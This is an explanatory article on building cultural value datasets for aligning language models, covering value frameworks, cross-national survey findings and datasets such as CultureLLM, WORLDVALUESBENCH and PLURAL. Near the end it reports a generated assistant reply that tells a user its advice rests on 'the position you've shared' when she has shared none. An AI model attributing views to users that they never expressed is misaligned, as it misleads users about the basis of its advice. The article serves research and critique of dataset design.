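# Constructing datasets that capture cultural values for language model alignment

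## What a cultural value dataset has to capture

A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then align the model, which means adjusting it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. In cultural alignment, they adjust it to fit what people in a particular community, such as Indonesia or Poland, believe and expect, including where those beliefs differ from beliefs elsewhere. For this they need a cultural value dataset, which is a collection of examples that show a community's values, most often a question with an answer. The community it describes is the target culture, and all others are non-target cultures.

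### Values, norms and knowledge

A value is a belief about what matters or how people ought to act, and it guides judgement across many situations. For example, the value that grown children owe their parents care bears on where to live, which job to take and what to do with savings. A norm is a rule for conduct in one kind of setting, such as taking off one's shoes at the door of a house. Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a community that an outsider can learn without sharing its beliefs. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture in language technology, gives the example of knowing which foods a kosher diet rules out. Dataset builders need to separate knowledge from values because a model can list every festival in Nigeria and still advise a Nigerian user as it would advise a Californian.

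Researchers cannot observe a culture's values directly, so they question individuals and infer the shared values from the pooled answers. Not every member of a society need share these values, as Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté note in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the preprint of their study. Like most researchers, they use country to stand for culture, which they concede is a "gross simplification". Countries are convenient because the big value surveys sample and report by country.

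A country, however, contains several languages, religions and generations, and some communities live on both sides of a border. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that such labels can make a culture look fixed and uniform, though it is often neither. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, followed 40 countries through roughly two decades of survey data and found only four whose values had barely changed.

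### Three frameworks

Most cultural datasets that rest on social science borrow from one of three frameworks. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten basic types, including tradition, security, benevolence and self-direction, and arranged them in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposing values conflict. Researchers measure these values with the Schwartz Value Survey or the Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that both are now commonly used to test language models as well.

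Geert Hofstede's framework comes from management studies. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) traces it to a survey of 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries. Hofstede derived four dimensions from the survey and later expanded them to six: power distance (how far people accept unequal authority), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each dimension's score combines the average answers to four of 24 questions. In the version that *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) applies to models, individualism equals 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) plus a constant, where m04 is the mean answer to question 4, and so on.

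Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built their cultural map on the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviewers have questioned national samples in seven waves since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 people in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026). The WVS and the European Values Study together form the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). Inglehart and Welzel reduced ten indicators, such as the importance of God, national pride and trust in other people, to two axes and plotted each country as a point on them. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, family authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation.

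### The default lean

Researchers can use the map to see where a model stands when the prompt names no country. Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how "a population of adults" would respond to the ten indicators. The models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the surveyed countries. The average country is only 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so an estimate at the centre would have been closer on average.

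*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of the direction of the error. The study told five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to answer as an average human being in one of 234 occupations, without specifying a nationality. Most occupational fields landed on the self-expression side of the map, close to Protestant Europe. Accounting and cyber defence shifted towards the Confucian countries, and theology towards the traditional end, but all the fields stayed within a narrow part of the map. This shared location is a sturdier finding than the differences between occupations, which can't be checked for accuracy because nobody surveyed real accountants or theologians for comparison.

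Studies that use other measures mostly agree, with some odd exceptions. Liu and colleagues compared models' and countries' full distributions of answers to 144 WVS questions. Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the country's. For each question, they divide this distance by its maximum and subtract the result from 1. They then average over the questions, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar, but it also scored 0.89 for Chile and did surprisingly well for Mongolia. Using Hofstede's questions, Luther and Brown found that five of eight models were closest to the United States, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. They compared only six countries, so these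 matches are coarse. In the journal version of their study, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models on 63 questions in 11 languages and found a persistent bias towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

The lean also appears outside questionnaires. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examines 840 responses by three frontier models to personal dilemmas, for users in ten countries. The responses were more individualist than the WVS data for those countries, with the largest gap for Nigeria. Japan was the only country for which the responses were less individualist, apparently because the models fell back on an old stereotype of Japanese tradition.

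Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on all three populations, and none did best on its own country's population. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had the worst fit of all nine combinations when tested on Chinese respondents. Its size may explain part of that result, since it was much the smallest of the three, but DeepSeek's models also did badly on China in Luther and Brown's test. "Western by default" is therefore a fair description of the general tendency, with Chile and Japan as exceptions. The preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* leaves open whether this tendency comes more from the text that models learn from or from later adjustment by American companies.

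### From prompting to training

The easiest remedy is role-play prompting, in which the developer or user tells the model to answer as a member of a culture, without changing its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). When Daryani and colleagues named the country in the prompt, the average error on the map fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Their models, though, were forecasting a population's answers, which differs from answering as one of its members. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, compares such framings over some 21,000 responses. Mentioning a country often changed the answers considerably, but not always towards those of the country's people. When Luther and Brown prompted eight models to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France.

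A prompt also works only if somebody supplies it each time. Training builds the change into the model, and two methods recur in this field:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers until it becomes more likely to produce answers like them. Chakraborty and colleagues found it by far the most common training method in cultural work.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the model's earlier state as the reference point. If the rejected answer is one that a neighbouring culture would give, the pair spells out a contrast that an SFT example leaves implicit.

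Either way the model can only learn what the examples contain, so the choice of examples becomes the central problem.

### The view from inside and the view from outside

Anthropologists have long distinguished two ways of studying a culture. The emic view describes it from inside, in terms its members would recognise. The etic view compares it with other cultures, using common terms for all of them. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws one requirement from each view and scores examples on both. The emic requirement is representativeness, which means that the examples should cover what is central and widely held in the target culture, without redundancy. The etic requirement is distinctiveness, which means that the examples should show what sets the target culture apart, especially from closely related ones, such as China from Japan and Korea.

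The two requirements follow less closely from the etic and emic approaches than they seem to. An etic comparison reveals similarities as readily as differences, but Yao and colleagues keep only the differences. An emic study may focus on what members of a culture disagree about, whereas representativeness as they define it favours what members agree on. Still, the requirements are clear enough to apply to single examples, for instance with China as the target culture and the United States as the comparison.

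| | Distinctive | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Central** | *What does a man need to give a woman when they marry?* A betrothal gift, the cost of the wedding, and the main responsibility for the couple's finances. | *How important is family in your life?* Very important. I would put it before almost anything else. |
| **Marginal** | *How should I hang the character for good fortune at New Year?* Upside down, because the word for "upside down" sounds like the word for "arrive". | *What colour of folder should I use for my receipts?* Any colour, as long as you label it. |

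The marriage question comes from Yao and colleagues, who show three different answers to it and tag them with Schwartz's values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The other three pairs are invented illustrations. The answer about family describes something most Chinese people would call central to their lives, but it isn't distinctive, because an American could give it word for word. The answer about New Year is distinctive enough to puzzle most Americans, but a model would learn nothing from it about how Chinese people think one ought to live. A developer therefore has to select for both centrality and distinctiveness to avoid collecting many statements about family that other cultures share, or customs that reveal little about values.

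Yao and colleagues believe that real datasets fail in both of these ways. In their analysis, CulturePark, which extends WVS questions with model-written opinions, focuses on important but shared topics such as gender equality, while the culture-specific material in CultureData is too superficial to connect with core values. They were promoting their own dataset, so an independent check would be more convincing.

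A table of single pairs leaves out some complications. Distinctiveness depends on which cultures are compared. Japanese families also have a tradition of betrothal gifts, so if the table compared China with Japan instead of the United States, the marriage pair would move towards the right-hand column, while its importance within China would stay the same. Beliefs also vary within a culture. Two countries can differ in how many people hold a belief, with a sizeable minority in each, and one question with one answer cannot show that.

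The third complication is redundancy, which can only be seen by comparing pairs. Fifty versions of the marriage question would all sit in the top left cell and cover only a small part of Chinese life. Developers often look for such repetition with embedding similarity. A separate model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and developers treat texts with close vectors as similar. This is a weak test for a dataset about values because it captures topics better than positions. Two answers that take opposite sides on obedience to parents may score as similar.

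### The people behind the data

Representativeness concerns the content of the examples. It is easily confused with population coverage, which is how well the people behind the data reflect the make-up of the community. If a perfectly balanced national panel answers questions about snacks, population coverage is excellent, but a developer learns very little about values. A single well-informed ethnographer might still write examples that cover a culture's central beliefs.

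The standard surveys have both kinds of gap. Hofstede's first respondents all worked for one company, so his data left out farmers and pensioners, however broad his questions were. The WVS has much better samples, but its content has gaps. Daryani and colleagues had to drop five of the map's thirteen component variables for Iraq, including the importance of God, respect for authority and the acceptability of homosexuality, because too few respondents had recorded answers in at least one wave. For Egypt they had to drop the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. They note that such gaps cluster around politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. A developer who turned those surveys into training data would have a sound sample of Egyptians but, for some waves, no data on several of the subjects where Egyptian values matter most.

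### How researchers build these datasets now

Chakraborty and colleagues examined 320 papers that contribute a cultural dataset and sorted their methods into four groups. Some researchers have crowdworkers, native speakers or specialists write or label the data. Others adapt existing material, from social media to school exams. Others start from cultural research, such as the WVS or the theories of Hofstede and Schwartz, and others generate text by machine translation or with language models. Most projects mix these methods. The two most common combinations are human curation of existing sources, where people write questions from local books and websites, and "co-creation", where a model expands a small amount of material drawn from people or theory and people often check the result.

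The survey covers papers up to 2025, mainly from one archive, the ACL Anthology. It records how researchers made their datasets but does not test how good the datasets are. More than 50 of the papers offer data for aligning models with a culture's values, and over 100 offer data on cultural knowledge, but fewer than 20 papers for each aim propose a way to improve a system. Researchers also seldom reuse one another's methods for generating data.

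Of the four approaches, the one grounded in cultural research is the least common. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as researchers giving up conceptual rigour for scale and convenience, because collecting any data labelled with a country or language is quicker than starting from a theory of what its people value.

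## What studies of people show about shared and distinctive values

Developers who do start from cultural research can draw on decades of work by psychologists and anthropologists on how much values differ between societies. Much of this work points to more agreement than developers might expect.

### A ranking that most societies share

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) pooled answers from 63 nations. Respondents rated single values, such as honesty, wealth or obedience, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings within each of Schwartz's ten value types. They used three sets of samples: adults from 13 nations who roughly resembled the population of their country or city, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students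 from 54.

Benevolence (care for the people one is close to) came first in all three sets, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) took the next two places, and power came last. To see whether individual nations followed this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages of the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 adult samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

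The first two columns of figures below show the average rating across the 13 nations and how widely the nations varied around it (the standard deviation). The last two show how far teachers in Singapore differed from the worldwide average for teachers, and how far students in the United States differed from the worldwide average for students.

| Value | Average, 13 nations | Spread between nations | Singapore teachers | US students |
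|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 0.27 | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.21 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| Security | 4.38 | 0.42 | +0.46 | −0.13 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 0.47 | +0.39 | +0.20 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 0.39 | −0.25 | +0.52 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 0.52 | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 0.39 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 0.55 | +0.56 | +0.14 |
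| Power | 2.35 | 0.41 | +0.09 | +0.28 |

The three values that people rate highest are also the three on which nations differ least. Teachers in Singapore, for example, rated benevolence second of the ten values, but teachers everywhere rate it that highly. They rated tradition only seventh, yet it stood further above the worldwide average than any other value. A developer who looked only at Singapore's ranking would write many examples about kindness to family and friends and might overlook tradition. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that a culture's ranking is easy to misread without a worldwide baseline, much as a personality score is without the norms for the test.

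They tentatively explain the common order by what groups need to survive. Benevolence keeps families and other close groups cooperating, self-direction leads people to work and solve problems, and the pursuit of power tends to damage relationships.

The correlations make the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. Each is calculated from only ten numbers, and because these range from 2.35 to 4.72, a nation can differ noticeably from the average on several values and still score above 0.9. Teachers' and students' scores, for example, correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

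All the black African samples, and the students in Fiji and the Philippines, were a large exception. People in these groups rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. The correlation fell to 0.57 for Ugandan students. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households, often of more than ten people, need obedience to run smoothly and leave little room for privacy. Data from some of these samples were unreliable, which probably explains part of the gap, but the African samples without that problem showed the same order. The pattern did not appear in the 13 adult samples because the only African one consisted of employed white South Africans.

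### Differences between countries and within them

A national average does not show how much people in that country agree with one another. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in individual answers that lies between countries. Suppose national averages for some value have a standard deviation of 0.3, while individual answers within each country have a standard deviation of 0.9. Squaring these gives variances of 0.09 and 0.81, so a tenth of the total variance lies between countries and the rest lies between people in the same country.

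*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined how much people agree on values within and across countries, using three datasets with different measures of values. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, who completed the Schwartz Value Survey. The second covered representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359 people), who completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the third covered World Values Survey samples from 62 countries (84,887 people). Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. People everywhere largely agreed that values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence were highly important. For a value to define a culture, people would have to agree on it with their compatriots and differ from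 outsiders, and only conformity looked like a good candidate.

Inglehart and Welzel concluded from their map that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, quote this claim and dispute it for Europe. They studied 61,299 people from 33 countries who had compared themselves with 21 short portraits of other people, and used latent class analysis to group them by their overall pattern of answers. The analysis produced six classes, and every country contained all six. The proportions differed between countries and were more even in Nordic and Western Europe than in Mediterranean and post-communist countries. The largest class, with 38% of respondents, consisted of people with no very pronounced preferences.

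The map's indicators include divisive matters such as religion, while Schwartz's questionnaires cover broad aims that few people anywhere reject. European countries are also fairly similar to one another, but that cannot fully explain the consensus, since Fischer and Schwartz found it across 62 countries in the WVS too. How much difference a researcher finds therefore depends heavily on the questions asked.

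### The cultural fixation index

In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) measured the cultural distance between pairs of countries using the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure how far two populations differ in their genes. They treated each survey question as a place in the genome and each answer as a gene variant. The index divides the variance between groups by the total variance. It is 0 when two countries give the same answers in the same proportions and 1 when everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no.

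For example, suppose that 70% of people in one country agree with a statement and 50% do in another of equal size. The average is 60%, and each country is 0.1 away from it, so the variance between them is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance for a yes/no question is the average share of yes answers times the average share of no answers, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The index is 0.01/0.24, or about 0.04. (The formula as Muthukrishna and colleagues print it divides by the number of groups minus one, which would double this result. The calculation here fits their own illustration, in which total disagreement scores 1.)

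For a question with more than two answers, the index calculates the same two quantities for each answer and adds each one up across the answers before dividing. The distance between two countries is the average over all questions. The index therefore compares whole distributions, whereas Hofstede's scores compare averages. Brazil and Turkey look alike on his individualism scale, with scores of 38 and 37, although Brazilians vary more in their beliefs.

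Muthukrishna and colleagues used WVS answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. Some of the distances they report are:

| Country | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
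| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

These numbers are easier to grasp as gaps in opinion. If the shares of people who give a particular answer in two countries are equally far above and below 50%, the index equals the square of the gap between those shares. A distance of 0.15, as between the United States and China, would then mean a gap of 39 percentage points, such as 69% against 31%. For the United States and Canada, the gap would be 16 points. The real figures are averages over many questions, and the countries differ little on some and far more on others.

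Developers can use the distances to correct their guesses about which cultures are close. Yao and colleagues treat South Korea and Japan as closely related to China. On this measure, South Korea is close to China, but Japan is slightly further from it than Germany is. Vietnam is the closest to China. Distances from one country are also a poor guide to how far apart the others are. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China, yet they are 0.261 apart, more than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

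Singapore's results show the risk of relying on a single measure. Its teachers looked very conservative in Schwartz and Bardi's comparison, but in the World Values Survey, Singapore is closer to the United States than Great Britain is. The earlier sample had only 149 teachers, and the two questionnaires cover different topics, so neither result refutes the other.

The same index shows that some countries vary much more internally than others. Regions of India differ from one another by 0.11 on average, nearly the distance between the United States and Japan. The average is 0.09 between regions of the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. These figures are rough, because Muthukrishna and colleagues accepted regions with as few as 100 respondents, but they suggest that a dataset of Indian values has more variation to cover than one of American values.

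Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, found similar cultural distances from the United States and China with a different method. They trained models to identify a respondent's country from WVS answers, because culturally distant countries are easier to tell apart. Their method also shows which questions best distinguish a given pair of countries, which a developer looking for distinctive examples needs to know.

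### Recovering a culture's answers from agreement

Large surveys show how common a belief is. Anthropologists more often interview a few informants to learn what the community as a whole holds to be true, without knowing in advance which informants to trust. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) solved this problem with a model that uses the same interviews to estimate both the community's answers and how well each informant knows them, an approach now called cultural consensus theory.

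The model gives each informant a competence, which is the probability that they know the culture's answer to a question. When they don't know it, they guess. If two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 answer a list of true/false questions, both will know the answer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of them, and will agree on those. On the other 60%, at least one is guessing, so they agree half the time by luck, which adds 30%. A researcher who compares their answers will therefore find about 70% agreement. Doubling this and subtracting 1 removes the agreement due to luck and leaves 0.4, the product of the two competences.

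A researcher cannot tell from one pair of informants who knows more, because competences of 1 and 0.4 would also give a product of 0.40. Adding a third informant solves this. If her competence is 0.6, her corrected agreement is 0.48 with the first informant and 0.30 with the second. The researcher multiplies the first informant's two agreements and divides by the agreement between the other two, which gives 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is the first informant's competence, found without an answer key. With a larger panel, the researcher arranges all the corrected agreements in a matrix and looks for the competences that best reproduce it.

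A weighted vote then determines the answer key. For true/false questions, an informant with competence D gets a weight of log((1 + D)/(1 − D)). This is log 9 for a competence of 0.8 and log 3 for 0.5, so one informant at 0.8 counts as much as two at 0.5. Small panels can be enough. An informant with a competence of 0.5 answers correctly 75% of the time, counting lucky guesses, and the majority of nine such informants will be right about 95% of the time.

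All of this assumes that the informants share one culture, which researchers can check using the matrix. If everyone's answers reflect a single answer key, one pattern explains nearly all the agreement, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue (a measure of how much a pattern explains) is much larger than the next. Researchers usually look for a ratio of at least three to one. If the panel mixes two communities with different keys, people agree within their own group but not across groups, and the ratio falls.

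The model also assumes that competence is steady across the questions and that informants answer independently. The second assumption is easier to violate without noticing. Informants who have discussed the questions, or who all repeat the same schoolbook, will agree whether or not they know anything, and the model will assign them high competence. The same problem arises when one language model plays all the informants. The University of Manchester's *Cultural Consensus Analysis*, a teaching page on the method, stresses that agreement amounts to knowledge only under specific conditions.

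Its examples of suitable subjects include medicinal plants and the names of ethnic groups, where a person can know the answer. Values fit less easily. An informant asked whether an unmarried daughter should live with her parents might give her own opinion or report what most people around her think. If she gives her own opinion and it is unusual, the model will rate her as incompetent, however well she understands her neighbours. Dataset builders who want to use the theory should therefore ask for the prevailing view. Even then, the method finds a dependable answer only where a prevailing view exists.

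### Objections to comparing survey scores

Survey comparisons assume that the same answer means the same thing in every country. Suppose that the Polish wording of "respecting tradition" sounds nobler than the Portuguese. Poles might then rate it a point higher without being any more traditional. Psychometricians call the required condition measurement invariance and distinguish three levels:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions group together as measures of the same value in each country.
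- Metric invariance means that a given increase in the value raises the answers by the same amount everywhere.
- Scalar invariance means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

Comparing national averages requires scalar invariance, which surveys that span many countries often don't achieve. The Portrait Values Questionnaire also has this problem. *Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) examined whether the European Social Survey's version of the questionnaire was adequate in 20 countries.

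Schwartz and Bardi analysed each culture separately, kept 45 individual values whose meaning was nearly the same across cultures, and dropped 11, including true friendship, meaning in life and a spiritual life. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may also make cultures look more alike than they are. If Indians and Swedes mean different things by a spiritual life, a dataset about either culture should include that difference.

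Differences between countries may also reflect response style, since people in some countries favour the ends of a scale and people in others avoid them. Magun and colleagues use Schwartz's usual remedy of subtracting each person's average rating from each of their answers. Someone who gives tradition a 6 and averages 5 then gets the same score for tradition as someone who gives it a 4 and averages 3. The corrected scores show only people's relative priorities, so they can't be used to tell whether one population cares more about everything.

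Muthukrishna and colleagues instead merged points on each scale, counting "very important" and "rather important" as one answer. Their distances therefore reflect opposing views but not differences of degree. If nearly all Egyptians called religion very important and nearly all Italians called it rather important, the index would show no difference.

A related worry is that people may judge themselves against those around them. A Singaporean who considers herself not especially obedient may be comparing herself with other Singaporeans, and if everyone does this, real differences between countries will shrink or disappear in their answers. Fischer and Schwartz tested this effect and response style, and ruled them out as explanations for the consensus they found.

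Schwartz and Bardi also tested whether the common ranking depends on the particular values in the questionnaire. They split the items randomly into two halves twenty times, and the two halves gave similar importance scores, with a mean correlation of 0.82. In response to the objection that people merely profess these values, they cite studies from 19 countries and territories in which people's ratings were related to what they did, such as how they voted or which occupation they chose.

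These replies support the ranking of abstract values, but they don't show that people agree on how to act on them. Two people may both rank helpfulness highly and still disagree about whether being helpful means they must give a cousin a job. A dataset of everyday questions could therefore capture more cultural difference than Schwartz's questionnaire, if its questions cover such cases.

### What a random sample of questions would record

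Suppose a developer picks value questions at random from a survey and records one person's answer to each. If 70% of people in the target culture and 50% in the comparison culture say yes to a question, a yes answer is weak evidence of where the speaker comes from. It raises the probability that they come from the target culture from 50% to only 58%, assuming both cultures were equally likely beforehand. Even on an evenly divided question with the average distance between the United States and China, a randomly chosen American and Chinese person would disagree about 57% of the time, compared with 43% for two people from the same country.

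Most examples in such a dataset would thus record what the two cultures share, or what people in both of them argue about. Small differences add up, which is why Liew and colleagues could identify countries from many answers at once, but most of a developer's few thousand examples would do little to separate the cultures. Choosing questions on which the target culture differs from others is more efficient, and survey distances can guide which cultures to compare it with.

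Choosing only those questions would cause a different error. Singapore's teachers value tradition unusually highly, but they still rate benevolence higher (4.67 versus 3.58). A model that learned only how they differ from the average would wrongly portray them as caring more about tradition than about their families and friends.

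## Training data built from survey answers

Value surveys hold answers from more people than any developer could afford to interview. But each answer is a choice among a few fixed options, and language models learn from text. To use the surveys for training, a developer has to decide how to summarise conflicting answers and what kind of text should express them.

### One answer for each culture

In an early attempt, *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) chose 50 of the 294 questions in the WVS and rewrote them by hand as prompts. For example, the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" became a request to pick a number from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The label, the answer the model should learn to give, was the average answer in the culture's survey data.

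Fifty examples are too few to train a model well, so Li and colleagues created new versions of each question and kept the original label. GPT-4 reworded the questions, and a filter kept only rewordings whose embedding similarity to the original was above 0.8. They kept five rewordings per question. GPT-4 then suggested synonyms for some of the words, and after filtering again, each rewording yielded two examples. This produced 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new examples per culture, and training a model on them cost about $6.

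Some rewordings that change the meaning still get past the filter. One published rewording of the statement about proud parents describes a goal to "bring vanity to my parents". Someone who strongly agrees with the original might well reject this version, but it has the same label. Such errors are probably uncommon, since 50 people rated a sample of the pairs for similarity and gave them an average of 4.6 out of 5.

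A more serious limitation is that the 550 examples contain only 50 opinions. Rewording the questions helps a model handle unfamiliar phrasing, but it doesn't make the data cover more of a culture. Several of the 50 questions also have little to do with values. Seven ask how often robberies, street fights and similar things happen in the respondent's neighbourhood, and eight ask about the effects of immigration, such as whether it raises unemployment. Li and colleagues also looked for questions that language models could answer clearly, which probably favoured subjects the models already handled well.

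### What a single label loses

Li and colleagues defined cultures by language. They averaged answers from Jordan and Iraq for their Arabic label, and answers from Mexico and Argentina for their Spanish label. They first checked that the paired countries gave similar answers, but averaging still hides disagreement within each country.

Suppose that 35% of a country's people strongly agree that men make better political leaders than women, 15% agree, 20% disagree and 30% strongly disagree. If the answers are numbered from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the average is 2.45. The nearest option is "agree", which the fewest people chose. A developer could instead use the most common answer, usually called the majority label, but this would be "strongly agree", which 65% did not choose. The table shows how far each summary is from the real answers, using the Wasserstein distance scaled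 so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| What the dataset records | Distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, "strongly agree" | 0.48 |
| The average, rounded to "agree" | 0.38 |
| Equal shares of all four answers | 0.05 |
| Every respondent's own answer | 0 |

For this divided country, assuming that every answer is equally popular works far better than either label.

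Single labels also distort the differences between cultures. If 90% of people in one country and 55% in another say yes to a question, both countries get the label "yes", which hides a large difference. If the shares are 51% and 49%, the countries get opposite labels even though they barely differ. A developer looking for examples that distinguish the cultures would miss the first question and choose the second.

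*WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) avoided these losses by keeping respondents separate. Each example combines facts about one WVS respondent, such as country, age and education, with a question and that person's rating. The dataset uses 42 questions about people's backgrounds and 239 about their values. With 93,278 respondents, this produced 21.5 million examples, or about 230 per person.

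A model can learn how much people disagree from their individual survey answers. If 100 people with the same background answer a question and 35 of them strongly agree, a model in supervised fine-tuning minimizes its loss by giving "strongly agree" a probability of 35%. If the question has only a single label, the model minimizes its loss by giving that label a probability of 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also kept only questions whose options form a scale, and reordered the options where the survey had listed them out of order, as in "better off", "worse off", "about the same". A developer can then treat a 2 as a smaller mistake than a 10 when the right answer is 1. A method that treats the options as unrelated categories would count both as equally bad.

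Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that shows how little a majority label conveys. On 36 of the questions, they compared several models with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in a person's group, defined by continent, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The baseline did about as well as Alpaca and Vicuna, two small and now dated models, but all three did worse than an even spread over all the ratings, which uses no information about the group. People across a continent disagree more than people in one country do, so national majority labels would usually lose less information.

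The drawback of this fidelity is that the examples consist of ratings. A model that has learned to predict "2" for a rural Turkish woman with a secondary education has not learned how to advise a user who asks whether to take in a widowed mother. Zhao and colleagues built the dataset mainly for testing models, and they advise caution about aligning a model with any single respondent, who may be unusual for the group.

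### From a survey answer to advice

PLURAL, a dataset released in July 2026, keeps data on individual respondents and also turns their answers into advice. Its developers started from IVS data on 156,658 people in 92 countries. One is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, who lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. The survey asks respondents whether they have taken part in various forms of political action, might do so or never would. She appears to have said that she would never join an unofficial strike, judging by the example the developers derived from her answer.

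Her answer first had to pass a filter on subject matter. The survey's questions fall into 59 groups, and the developers wanted only those about values. They followed the psychologist Milton Rokeach in distinguishing three kinds of belief. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. Descriptive beliefs concern how things are, such as whether elections are rigged, and primitive beliefs are convictions people hold whatever the evidence, such as belief in God. The developers counted only prescriptive beliefs as values, a rule that would have excluded CultureLLM's questions about robberies.

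Two of the developers sorted the groups independently and agreed on 47 of the 59. They kept all 35 groups that either of them had called prescriptive and added six more on review, which left 41. Both developers may have initially called as few as 23 of these prescriptive, so the boundary is unclear. For example, the Brazilian woman's answer strictly reports what she would do, which may differ from what she thinks people ought to do. The treatment of faith is also debatable, because many believers would say that their ideas of right conduct come from their belief in God.

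She then had to be among the 100 people the developers drew from each country. They divided respondents by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which makes 24 cells, and drew from each cell in proportion to its share of the population. To choose the sample size, they simulated 10,000 samples at each of many sizes. They looked for a size at which, in 99% of samples, fewer than 5% of the people would have to change cells for the sample to match the country exactly. Each country needed between 50 and 100 people, so they used 100.

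Next, a language model received her demographic details, the survey question and her answer, with instructions to write five varied triplets. Each triplet consists of a first-person request for advice, a preferred answer that follows from the respondent's survey answer, and a dispreferred answer that contradicts it. In the published example, the user's coworkers want to strike unofficially over dangerous conditions at their factory, which has had two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred answer advises her to stay out of the strike and report the danger through official channels, while the dispreferred answer advises her to join.

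The developers told the model to take a side in each response and to argue well for both answers. If the dispreferred answers were all weak, a model trained with DPO could learn to prefer good arguments without learning anything about strikes.

In the last step, a model expanded each short answer into a full assistant reply. The preferred reply now warns the user about dismissal, stress and damage to her reputation, and the other reply tells her that management can't fire everyone. The model was given only the request and the position it had to defend. Its only information about the respondent was what the scenario contained, which in this case included nothing specific to Brazil. The preferred reply says that employers in "many places" can fire people for unauthorised strikes, but it does not mention Brazilian law.

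It also tells the user that the advice is "based on the position you've shared", although she has shared none. The phrase seems to be left over from the instruction to maintain a position. A model trained on many such replies could learn to attribute opinions to users who haven't expressed any.

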